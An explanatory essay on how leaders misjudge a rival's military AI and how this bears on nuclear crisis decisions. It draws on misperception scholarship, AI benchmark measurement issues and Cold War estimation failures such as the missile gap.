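# Misjudging a rival's military AI, and the psychology of nuclear decisions

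## What leaders must judge, and how a nuclear decision is made

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks people once thought needed human intelligence. Armed forces use it in intelligence, planning, cyber operations, targeting and weapons. A leader of a nuclear-armed state has to judge how strong a rival's military AI is and what the rival intends to do with it. These judgments matter most where AI might help an attacker find or disable nuclear forces, because a leader who thinks the country's deterrent is about to stop working has a reason to act early. Historians, psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades how such judgments go wrong, but nearly always in cases involving other weapons. No publicly known nuclear crisis began with a misjudged AI capability, so most of their findings apply to AI by analogy.

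### Two questions and four errors

A misperception is a mistaken belief about a rival's capability (what it could do) or intention (what it means to do). The belief can overestimate or underestimate either one. A state can easily have the capability for an attack it does not intend. British submarines could destroy Paris, for example, but no French government plans for this because France does not believe Britain intends it.

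Scholars differ on how broadly to define misperception. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, included wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react to one's own policies. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, limited the term to errors about the capabilities and intentions of adversaries and third states. He left out wrong expectations about the future, though he allowed that these matter in their own right. This difference matters for AI. Levy's definition would cover an error about whether a rival's software can track submarines today, but not a wrong forecast of whether it will in five years. A preventive attack depends on such a forecast, because the state strikes when it expects the balance to worsen. In a pre-emptive attack, the state acts on a judgment about the present, striking because an enemy attack seems imminent.

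Leaders can overrate or underrate each of the two objects, which gives four possible errors. The dangers in the table follow Levy's list of routes to war, including military overconfidence, arms races, pre-emptive strikes and failure to deter. The cases come from Jervis.

| Error | Typical danger | A case from before AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating capability | Needless arming, or a strike to forestall an advantage that does not exist | Before the Second World War, governments greatly overrated strategic bombing |
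| Underestimating capability | Military overconfidence, and too little preparation | Few people in 1940 expected a German blitzkrieg to bring France down |
| Overestimating hostility | A spiral of arming and counter-arming, or pre-emption against a rival that had no plan to attack | Disraeli's government, on one historian's reading, greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions |
| Underestimating hostility | Failed deterrence, and concessions that an aggressor takes for weakness | The appeasers of the 1930s misread Hitler |

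Leaders make these errors in combination. Jervis worried most about military optimism paired with diplomatic pessimism, where a government thinks it can win now, sees little hope of a settlement and expects its military position to decline. These beliefs are logically independent, but he suspected that they are linked psychologically, because pessimism about the future tempts leaders to exaggerate their chance of victory today, which at least offers a way out. A state that believed it led in military AI but would lose the lead within two years would be in this position.

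Not every error makes war more likely. In his lecture notes on the causes of war, *What Were They Thinking?*, Van Evera points out that an insecure state may refrain from fighting because it does not know how insecure it is, although he thinks misperceptions more often raise the risk. Levy noted that a state which underrates a rival's hostility may make friendly gestures that calm the rival. A state that rightly sees its neighbour as peaceful may also let its forces run down, giving the neighbour an opportunity it cannot resist. The table therefore gives tendencies, and a leader cannot infer the outcome from the error.

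### Why "assume the worst" is not a safe rule

A government that cannot tell what a rival wants might assume the worst and arm accordingly. The risk is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the best-known treatment, and his *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001) sets out the mechanism again. No authority enforces agreements between states, and even a state that is certain of its rival's goodwill today cannot be certain of it in ten years. It therefore acquires the means to protect itself, which usually also allow it to threaten others. The others arm in turn and come to see the first state as hostile, which seems to confirm the fear that started the process. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) credits this argument with explaining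 how states whose goals are basically compatible can still end up at war.

A state can also make the opposite mistake and take an aggressor for a frightened, defensive power. Jervis called this the World War II model, and it underlies most deterrence theory. The aggressor doubts that other states will fight, and their attempts to compromise strengthen that doubt. Conciliation, the natural remedy for a spiral, therefore makes this situation worse, and firmness would have helped even though it aggravates a spiral.

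Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defense, once argued for arming whenever Soviet intentions were in doubt. If the Soviet Union was aggressive, the weapons would be needed; if not, the United States would only have wasted money. Jervis quoted the argument as an example of a blind spot, because it omits the case in which a peaceful rival sees the build-up as a threat and acts on that belief. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state in 1950, made a related mistake when American troops advanced through Korea towards the Chinese border. He said China understood that the United States was no threat and so would not intervene to defend itself, but China did intervene.

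Assuming the best about a rival works no better than assuming the worst. In the 1930s, British leaders believed that German hostility came largely from a fear of encirclement, and they acted on that belief.

Jervis concluded that the two schools basically disagree about what a particular rival wants. That is hard to judge from outside, because the same hostile act can come from greed or from fear. In Jervis's account, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 looks at first like a security dilemma, in which each side only wanted to keep the other in check. Later scholarship indicated that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to press the United States over West Berlin, which is an offensive motive. But he had defensive reasons for caring so much about Berlin, since he wanted to keep West Germany from having nuclear weapons and to prop up the East German government. Scholars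 with access to archives still argue over the case, and a leader in the middle of a crisis has far less information than they do.

He advised choosing policies that will not fail disastrously if the assumption behind them is wrong, which means combining threats and a visible readiness to fight with reassurance and attention to the other side's interests. He admitted that neither officials nor academics had fully worked out how to do this. Nuclear weapons make it harder. The 1978 article used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each fears that the other will cheat, to argue that cooperation is more likely when being cheated does little harm. A state that misplaces its trust and loses its nuclear deterrent suffers about the greatest harm possible.

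### From warning to order

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons through an established chain of command. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists five functions under American doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision. Procedures and equipment support these functions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates of some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

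The American procedure is the best documented. It begins when sensors detect a possible attack and the warning passes up the chain. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president then joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and military advisers, hears the options and chooses one, and the communications system carries the order to the forces. The warning can be false. In 1983 the Soviet system signaled an American missile attack that was not happening, and the officer on watch judged the alert to be a malfunction.

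The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) reports analysts' estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. This estimate applies to a large missile attack with little warning, in which the president wants to launch before most of the incoming warheads land. Strategists call this launch under attack, or launch on warning. An earlier edition (2020) describes slower cases, in which a nuclear war grows out of a conventional war in Europe or begins with a limited attack. The president could also choose to wait, because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines might survive. Shanahan puts the time available at anything from minutes to days or weeks. The ten-minute deadline therefore depends partly on the president's confidence in the submarines, since a president who has come to doubt them cannot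 let it pass.

In the United States, only the president can decide whether and when to launch nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that this arrangement was meant partly to stop a rogue commander or an accident from starting a nuclear war. The worry has since shifted to an unwise first strike by the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* cites a poll in which 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with one person holding this power. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief, but, as Brookings (2020) observes, it does not squarely address nuclear use.

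Other states differ, and outsiders know less about them. The president holds the authority in France, and the prime minister holds it in Britain. In Russia the president holds it, but the defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have communication terminals, and public sources don't make clear whether either of them must agree. China's forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which the Communist Party leader chairs, and China publishes little about the procedure. Leaders often have to guess how fast a rival could act or who could stop it.

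Some of the machinery for nuclear decisions has long been automatic. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that, by most accounts, Perimeter would check for a reply from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It used no machine learning. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in a non-binding statement that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

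### What makes a leader want to strike first

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile missile launchers provide most of it because they are hard for an attacker to find. Counterforce attacks aim to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or the means of commanding them. Strategic stability means that no side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. War can still happen in a stable situation, but Horowitz argues that it should happen only because someone deliberately chose it, not because someone was afraid to wait.

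A hypothetical example shows why small errors of judgment can matter. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and thinks that ten survivors would be enough to make any attack on it ruinous for the attacker. If the rival has an 80% chance of finding and destroying each launcher, about 20 survive on average. If the chance is 95%, about five do. Underestimating the rival's tracking software by 15 percentage points could therefore lead the state to think its deterrent is safe when it is not.

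The belief can have effects even if it is false. Shanahan argues that if AI let a rival reliably locate submarines or mobile launchers, confidence in retaliation would erode and the temptation to pre-empt would grow. He adds that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command system, or reducing human oversight, could be destabilizing. States might also respond by changing their own posture. The *Introduction* to the journal roundtable in which Horowitz's essay appeared lists some of the options: adopting launch on warning for forces that have become vulnerable, lowering the threshold for nuclear use, or giving field commanders advance authority to launch. Each would make the state feel less exposed, but would also leave less time to decide or put more people in a position to make the mistake.

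### Why AI is harder to judge than missiles

Unlike missiles, AI does not come in units that someone can photograph and count, and the definition of AI keeps changing. Horowitz notes that people thought a program that could beat humans at chess would be an intelligent machine, but once one existed, they considered it ordinary software. Two analysts asked to rate a rival's "military AI" could therefore be rating different things.

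Military AI also has many different uses. The same techniques can sort satellite images, combine reports from many sensors, steer drones, look for submarines, probe networks or draft a commander's options. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision procedures. But he thought it almost certain that AI would enter adjacent systems, such as intelligence tools and conventional weapons, whose output reaches the same leaders. Those leaders may not know that AI shaped the information they receive. If a government has trouble tracing AI through its own forces, there is some reason to doubt its estimate of a rival's, especially since outsiders can observe only a limited amount of military AI.

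The performance of a rival's AI is also hard to judge, and the rival may misjudge it too. Horowitz describes a life cycle that begins with a period of hype, when users think a technology works better than it does and stop looking for its errors. Later there may be a trust gap, when it works better than they think. An analyst therefore has to estimate both how good the rival's system is and how good the rival believes it is. A state with great faith in poor tracking software may be more dangerous in a crisis than one whose generals distrust excellent software.

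### What kind of evidence there is

Horowitz says the evidence needed to assess AI's effect on strategic stability empirically does not yet exist, and he presents arguments for both alarm and calm. The argument for calm is that armed forces want systems that work and leaders dislike limiting their own options over nuclear use. It is plausible, but nobody has tested either argument in a crisis. With little direct evidence, researchers rely on history, laboratory and survey experiments, wargames and formal reasoning.

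Historical cases involve real leaders and real stakes, but Jervis listed several reasons why it is hard to measure misperception from them. It is hard to establish what a statesman believed rather than what he wanted others to think he believed. If he judged an event "probable" and it did not happen, that alone does not show he was wrong. Scholars also study wars more than quiet relationships, so they know little about how accurately states at peace perceive each other. This gap weakens Jervis's own tentative view that states overrate hostility more often than they underrate it.

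Experiments can change one factor while holding the rest constant, which never happens in history, but their participants seldom have a leader's responsibilities. Wargames put players in a situation closer to a crisis. Shanahan calls them crucial but insufficient, because no current model or simulation captures all of nuclear command and control under real pressure.

Scholars use formal reasoning, usually game theory, to work out when a false belief would change what a rational state does. The political scientist Arthur Stein used it to argue that misperception creates conflict only within a narrow range of situations. Levy objected that Stein had shown which conditions are needed but not how often they occur, and that narrow conditions can still be common. He also complained that the payoffs in such a game mix capability with intention, since how much a state wants a war depends partly on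 its chance of winning.

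## Estimating a rival's military AI

A rival's AI becomes a military threat only after several steps. The rival needs chips and electricity, and then a good model (the trained software). Its armed forces have to adopt the model and connect it to sensors and weapons. The resulting system then has to work in a war, against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. Outsiders can see the early steps far better than the later ones.

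### Chips and electricity

A foreign intelligence service can roughly estimate a country's computing power, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, and few companies make advanced chips. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that depends on such observation. The United States and China would watch each other's AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that came close to superintelligence, which the three define as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that either government could see enough to make this work.

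Arnold describes how American officials might see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Counting hardware can also produce an underestimate. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold therefore wants analysts to track algorithms, model architectures, data-efficient training methods, talent and energy as well as hardware. Most of these are hard to observe from outside, since a new training method may exist only in code and in the minds of a few researchers.

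Hardware also reveals little about its purpose. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, notes that computing power set aside for climate modelling could equally run simulations for military planning. He still thinks civilian and military work are easier to tell apart by computing power than by data or algorithms.

### The best models

Anyone can test a publicly released model. Leading Chinese companies increasingly publish open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run, and Arnold counts this as an advantage for American intelligence. But a test score depends heavily on how the evaluator runs the test.

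ARC Prize tests AI models on unfamiliar turn-based games without giving them instructions. Its 2026 paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference was the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The two scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0% respectively.

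Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness lets ARC Prize compare different companies' models under equal conditions, and the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's tools. A military analyst would need Standard scores to rank two countries' models and adapter scores to judge what a rival's engineers could get out of their own model. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other can mislead. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% adapter score, and many reports set it beside an older model's Standard score, GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had done this too. On the Standard harness the figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. The older model's scores also depended on its setup. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on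 the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how they tripled once the model could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to ordinary work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In January, METR (2026) described its confidence intervals as very wide. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The growth trend in time horizons also changed somewhat with the choice of tasks.

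In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the new time horizon for models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful.

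How good a model looks therefore depends on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone at the company succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer and so greatly overstate what AI can do in messy real work. Rankings also change with the task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, on an index from the research group Epoch AI, Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. A military analyst who asks only which country has the better AI may get an answer that is wrong for the use that matters.

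In a narrower comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capability for two leading Chinese open-weight models, and it warned against generalising from that figure. The comparison covers only published models, so it cannot rule out a better one that a Chinese laboratory has kept private.

Unreleased models make AI progress in the United States hard to estimate too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI), the commentator thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could say progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that Anthropic's internal models rule out that argument. Much of this evidence comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the pace of development there had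 very roughly doubled. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version of their findings, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. A foreign analyst who relies on public sources has even less evidence, although Arnold thinks lax security at American laboratories has made spying on them easier.

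Estimates also go out of date quickly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a newer version of Astra on 17 November. OpenAI claimed that the new model beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, but Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Claude's covered 113.

### Adoption and integration

A country can have the best AI models while its armed forces hardly use them. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Horowitz said that the history of military innovation gives no reason to assume that a technical breakthrough leads to government adoption. He worries that American companies will lead in AI while the American government lags because of its bureaucracy, its budgeting and the relationship between the president and Congress. China might reach the same technology later and adopt it faster. In that case, anyone who judged the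 two countries' military AI by their models would rank them in the wrong order.

Outsiders can learn something about a rival's military AI from contracts, published doctrine, exercises and the companies that its defence ministry works with. They can't easily see whether officers use the software, or for what. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to help armed forces most with organisation, planning and logistics, and not to replace human judgment in the confusion of war. If they are right, a rival could announce AI programmes in every branch of its forces and gain mainly better logistics, and an analyst who judged its fighting power by those announcements would overestimate it.

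It is also easy to underestimate a rival, because armed forces can adapt a civilian model quietly. Hickey notes that a language model for customer support could be repurposed for intelligence analysis, and one trained to help with medical diagnosis could be adapted for battlefield triage. He calls the work of turning a civilian system into a military one "convertibility costs", which include research, testing, special hardware and compatibility with older systems. Outsiders have time to notice a slow and expensive conversion. General-purpose models lower these costs, so an analyst waiting for signs of a large military programme may miss a small one that works.

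A rival's integration of AI with its sensors and weapons is even harder to observe. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, described in the same interview how software can combine phone records, satellite detections of radio signals and radar images into one picture for commanders. Outsiders may be able to count the satellites and weapons, but the connection between them is mostly software and procedure. Inspections might resolve the uncertainty, but states have a reason to refuse them. Hickey draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that when a technology is built deeply into military equipment, an inspector who checks it is also likely to learn the equipment's vulnerabilities.

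### Effect in battle

The war in Ukraine provides some evidence of how well military AI works against an enemy who fights back. Joshi had heard that elite pilots steering small attack drones by video link could hit their targets up to 70 to 75% of the time, but that average pilots managed perhaps 15 to 20%, partly because Russian jamming cut the signal. With software that recognises the target and steers the last few hundred metres, in some cases up to two kilometres, the hit rate rose above 80% after about 30 minutes of training. These are a journalist's figures from operators and from developers who have an interest in good results. Even so, they suggest that a narrow piece of software can change the fighting considerably. An analyst watching only the most advanced general models could have missed it.

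The software helped because the drone no longer needed its radio link at the end of the flight, but this advantage doesn't carry over to every setting. Joshi noted that radio waves hardly penetrate water and that acoustic modems are clumsy, so underwater drones have trouble receiving instructions or coordinating with each other. Someone who used the Ukrainian hit rates to judge a rival's ability to hunt submarines would probably overestimate it.

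An enemy will also try to deceive the software. Lonergan summarises Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve military deception more than it improves surveillance, and so act as a "fog of war machine". Hickey is less sure which effect will be stronger, because AI makes false information easier to produce and could leave commanders less certain of where the enemy's missiles are, but it also helps analysts sift large amounts of data.

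Finding a target does not guarantee hitting it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz gives the example of mobile missile launchers. An attacker would have to track many launchers at once, pass their positions to its weapons and wait for the weapons to arrive, by which time the launchers would have moved. Peacetime trials can test parts of this sequence but can't fully reproduce an enemy that has saved its best decoys for war, so the rival's own commanders don't know how well their system will perform.

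### Multiplying the links

The following numbers are invented for illustration. An analyst wants to know whether a rival could use AI to find and hit mobile launchers early in a war. The analyst puts the chance that the rival has a suitable model at 0.9. If it does, the chance that it has joined the model to its sensors is 0.5. If it has done that, the chance that it can make the system work in wartime is 0.4. And if the system works, the chance that the rival can act on its output in time is 0.5. The route succeeds only if all four conditions hold:

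0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.09

An analyst might anchor on the first number, 0.9, and adjust too little from it. An analyst who didn't adjust at all would overestimate the danger tenfold. Confirming that the model exists would raise the correct estimate only from 0.09 to 0.10, while learning that the rival had connected the model to its sensors would raise it to 0.20. This is a reason to spend less effort on the links that are easy to observe.

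The other three numbers are much less certain than the first. If each could be off by 0.2 in either direction, the result could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.26. An honest analyst would report that range along with the central figure.

Suppose the rival has five independent routes of this kind, perhaps against launchers, submarines, air bases, warning satellites and command networks, and each works with probability 0.09. The chance that all five fail is 0.91⁵, or about 0.62, so the chance that at least one works is about 0.38. An analyst who dismissed each route separately as unlikely would overlook a risk of more than one in three.

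In practice the routes would not be fully independent, because a rival would use some of the same models, satellites and engineers for several of them. The table uses the same invented numbers and changes only what the five routes share.

| What all five routes share | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 |
| The model | 0.37 |
| The model and its connection to the sensors | 0.30 |
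| Both of these, and whether the system works in wartime | 0.17 |
| All four links | 0.09 |

An analyst who adds up many separate threats should check whether they all rest on the same uncertain assumption. If every route depends on a satellite network that might not survive the first day of the war, the routes will mostly succeed or fail together. Their shared reliance on an AI model matters much less, because the rival almost certainly has one.

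The example is simpler than a real estimate because it treats each link as either working or failing. A real tracking system might find some launchers and lose others, and the defender would need to know how many.

### How beliefs about a technology change

Even a careful estimate of performance leaves out what the rival believes about its own system. Horowitz's cycle, which runs from hype to a trust gap, helps judge that belief. He calls the first stage the automation bias period, after the tendency to trust a machine too much. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews were falsely confident in their system's ability to tell friend from foe, which led to friendly fire.

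In the second stage, the trust gap, people trust a technology less than its performance warrants. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were mature, and research suggests that the delay hurt their army. More recently, a survey found that soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. In the third stage, calibration, experience brings people's beliefs about the technology into line with its performance.

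Horowitz calls the model notional. Some technologies improve steadily without a period of hype, and an early accident can set adoption back. People within the same organisation also differ in their confidence in AI. In research with Lauren Kahn, he found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it. A country's engineers could therefore judge the technology accurately while its political leaders still overrate it.

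Horowitz built the cycle around the systems that armed forces use themselves, so it needs some changes to apply to a rival's. Outsiders seldom see a rival's system fail, so they may overrate it for longer than its users do. They may instead keep underrating it if they see one conspicuous failure and miss the improvements that follow. A state may also assume that the rival's experience resembles its own. If its tracking software has just performed badly in an exercise, for example, its officers may be too quick to dismiss the rival's.

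An analyst also has to estimate where the rival is in the cycle. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival's software would find 40% of mobile launchers in wartime, but its generals believe it would find 90%. An outside analyst who correctly estimates 40% might conclude that the rival would never risk an attack, but the rival might risk one because it believes the 90% figure. An outsider could look for signs of that belief, such as whether the rival has retired older systems, cut the number of people who check the output, or written plans that would fail without the software. None of these signs is conclusive. A government may cut staff to save money, for example.

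### Whether hidden capability makes rivals cautious

Some scholars expect uncertainty about AI to restrain states. Geist argues that if AI makes it harder to know where an enemy's forces are, no one can count on a disarming strike, and nuclear deterrence holds. Horowitz was asked whether China might attack the United States to stop it from being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a human's. He replied that an attacker would need to believe that AGI is a finish line that brings a sudden jump in power, that second place is worthless, and that it knows what to hit and when. He doubts all three, and thinks a leader who was even slightly unsure would prefer trying to catch up to starting a war with a nuclear-armed state.

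Arnold fears that uncertainty will instead push leaders to attack. If a government sees signs that its rival is close to superintelligence, it can attack or wait for better information. Waiting looks very dangerous if the breakthrough could be sudden and the winner would dominate the world. The rival knows this and may expect an attack, which gives it a reason to strike first. Lonergan argues more generally that deterrence is more likely to fail when states have incomplete information about each other, so AI that improved their knowledge would help keep the peace. Secrecy also makes it hard for a state to demonstrate what its AI can do.

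The two sides are partly discussing different situations. Horowitz considered a surprise attack in peacetime and set aside the case of two states already in a crisis. Arnold's argument depends on superintelligence bringing lasting dominance, which is a much stronger assumption than that a rival has good tracking software. The secrecy that frightens the would-be attacker also weakens Arnold's scenario, because it makes the right targets hard to find. On present evidence, Horowitz has the better case about surprise attacks in peacetime.

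His case is less reassuring for a state that fears for its own nuclear forces, because attacker and defender can draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate. In the worked example, a rival that tried all five routes would have a 62% chance that all of them failed, which should make it cautious. But the defender would face a 38% chance that at least one worked. It might reasonably find that risk intolerable and put its forces on higher alert, which the rival would then have to interpret.

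## How estimates of rivals have gone wrong

Historians can check some past estimates of a rival's military capabilities against what the rival really had. In the best-documented cases, which concern nuclear weapons and conventional armies, analysts sometimes overestimated the rival and sometimes underestimated it.

### The German bomb

In August 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to urge work on an atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy nucleus, and many refugee physicists feared that Hitler would get the weapon first. They knew German physics was strong, but they knew very little about what the German government was doing with it.

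According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Hitler decided against an all-out atomic bomb programme in June 1942. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and labour elsewhere. The essay *Are you really in a race?* adds that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. America's Manhattan Project consumed 0.4% of the country's economic output in 1944.

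The historian Steury gives a different account in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), remarking in passing that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. That is hard to reconcile with the German government's decision three years earlier to turn down a full programme.

The scientists had inferred what a capable rival was doing from what it could do. This is worst-case reasoning, and they probably also engaged in some mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival thinks as we do. They thought the bomb was obviously worth a huge effort, but Speer was considering whether it could be ready before the war ended. An observer who knew how much labour and material the American project needed could have looked for a German project of similar size, though wartime secrecy would have made the search difficult.

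Even so, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. A decision based on a false belief can be defensible, but leaving that belief unexamined is harder to defend. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist who later wrote about the period, says that fear of a German monopoly drove the scientists until the day Germany surrendered.

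### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint forecast, that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Americans called the feared Soviet lead the missile gap.

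*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints a CIA history that compares a forecast the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of Soviet launchers analysts eventually established.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

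The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Counts of the real force vary a little. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* lists only two Soviet ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960. A later official estimate, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, also gives a maximum of four launchers at any time for the first-generation missile.

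The analysts had evidence of test flights and of the floor space in missile factories. They used the floor space to estimate how many missiles an efficient plant could make, then assumed that output would rise with practice and that more plants would open. Because the tests continued, they also assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile widely. But the missile's fuel could not stay in the tank for long and it needed enormous ground facilities, so Soviet leaders fielded only a few and waited for better designs. Analysts make the same unsupported assumption if they see a rival's impressive AI model and conclude that the rival's armed forces will use it.

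The figure of 500 predated the missile. In 1955 American air attachés counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air display, and Air Force analysts reasoned that about twice as many must exist. By 1956 the joint forecast was 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan explains that American targeting studies had estimated that a Soviet attack on the United States would require about 500 bombers. Analysts assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to make such an attack, so they expected it to build that many.

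CIA economists then studied the bombers' tail numbers and found that the factory was making the planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet Union built only 93. When the bomber forecast proved wrong, Kaplan writes, Air Force Intelligence kept the figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". This is an extreme case of anchoring, in which later estimates stay close to an early number.

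Each service also had an interest in the size of the estimate. In August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted a large missile force of its own, forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, forecast 200, and the CIA forecast 400. An executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington, who was preparing to run for president, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests.

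However, interests explain less of the error than this suggests. The Air Force's figure of 185 for mid-1961 was within the joint range, and even the low end of that range, which the Army and Navy had backed, was 35 times too high. The Army and Navy also had a budgetary reason to prefer low numbers, so their later, more accurate forecasts are weak evidence that their analysis was better.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and in June a CIA paper presented the claim as fact. Two years later Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax.

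By then there had been signs for several years that the Soviet Union was deploying fewer missiles than expected. In the summer of 1958 CIA scientists noticed that it had fired only six ICBMs, and none recently. A panel of outside experts then expected 20 to 30 more tests by July 1959, but counted only 15 by August. CIA analysts asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, and calculated that a force of 500 could need as many as 500,000 construction workers. They saw no trace of such an effort. In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range.

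The Air Force replied, correctly, that American spy planes had not covered most of the Soviet Union. Until they did, Air Force officers could attribute any lack of evidence to Soviet secrecy.

Satellite photographs ruled out that reply. The first successful Corona photographic satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. As coverage grew, analysts could see that suspected sites were something else or had barely been started. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. Ellsberg later recalled a 1961 estimate of exactly four, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats this, but the declassified estimates from that year are higher, and analysts settled on four only afterwards.

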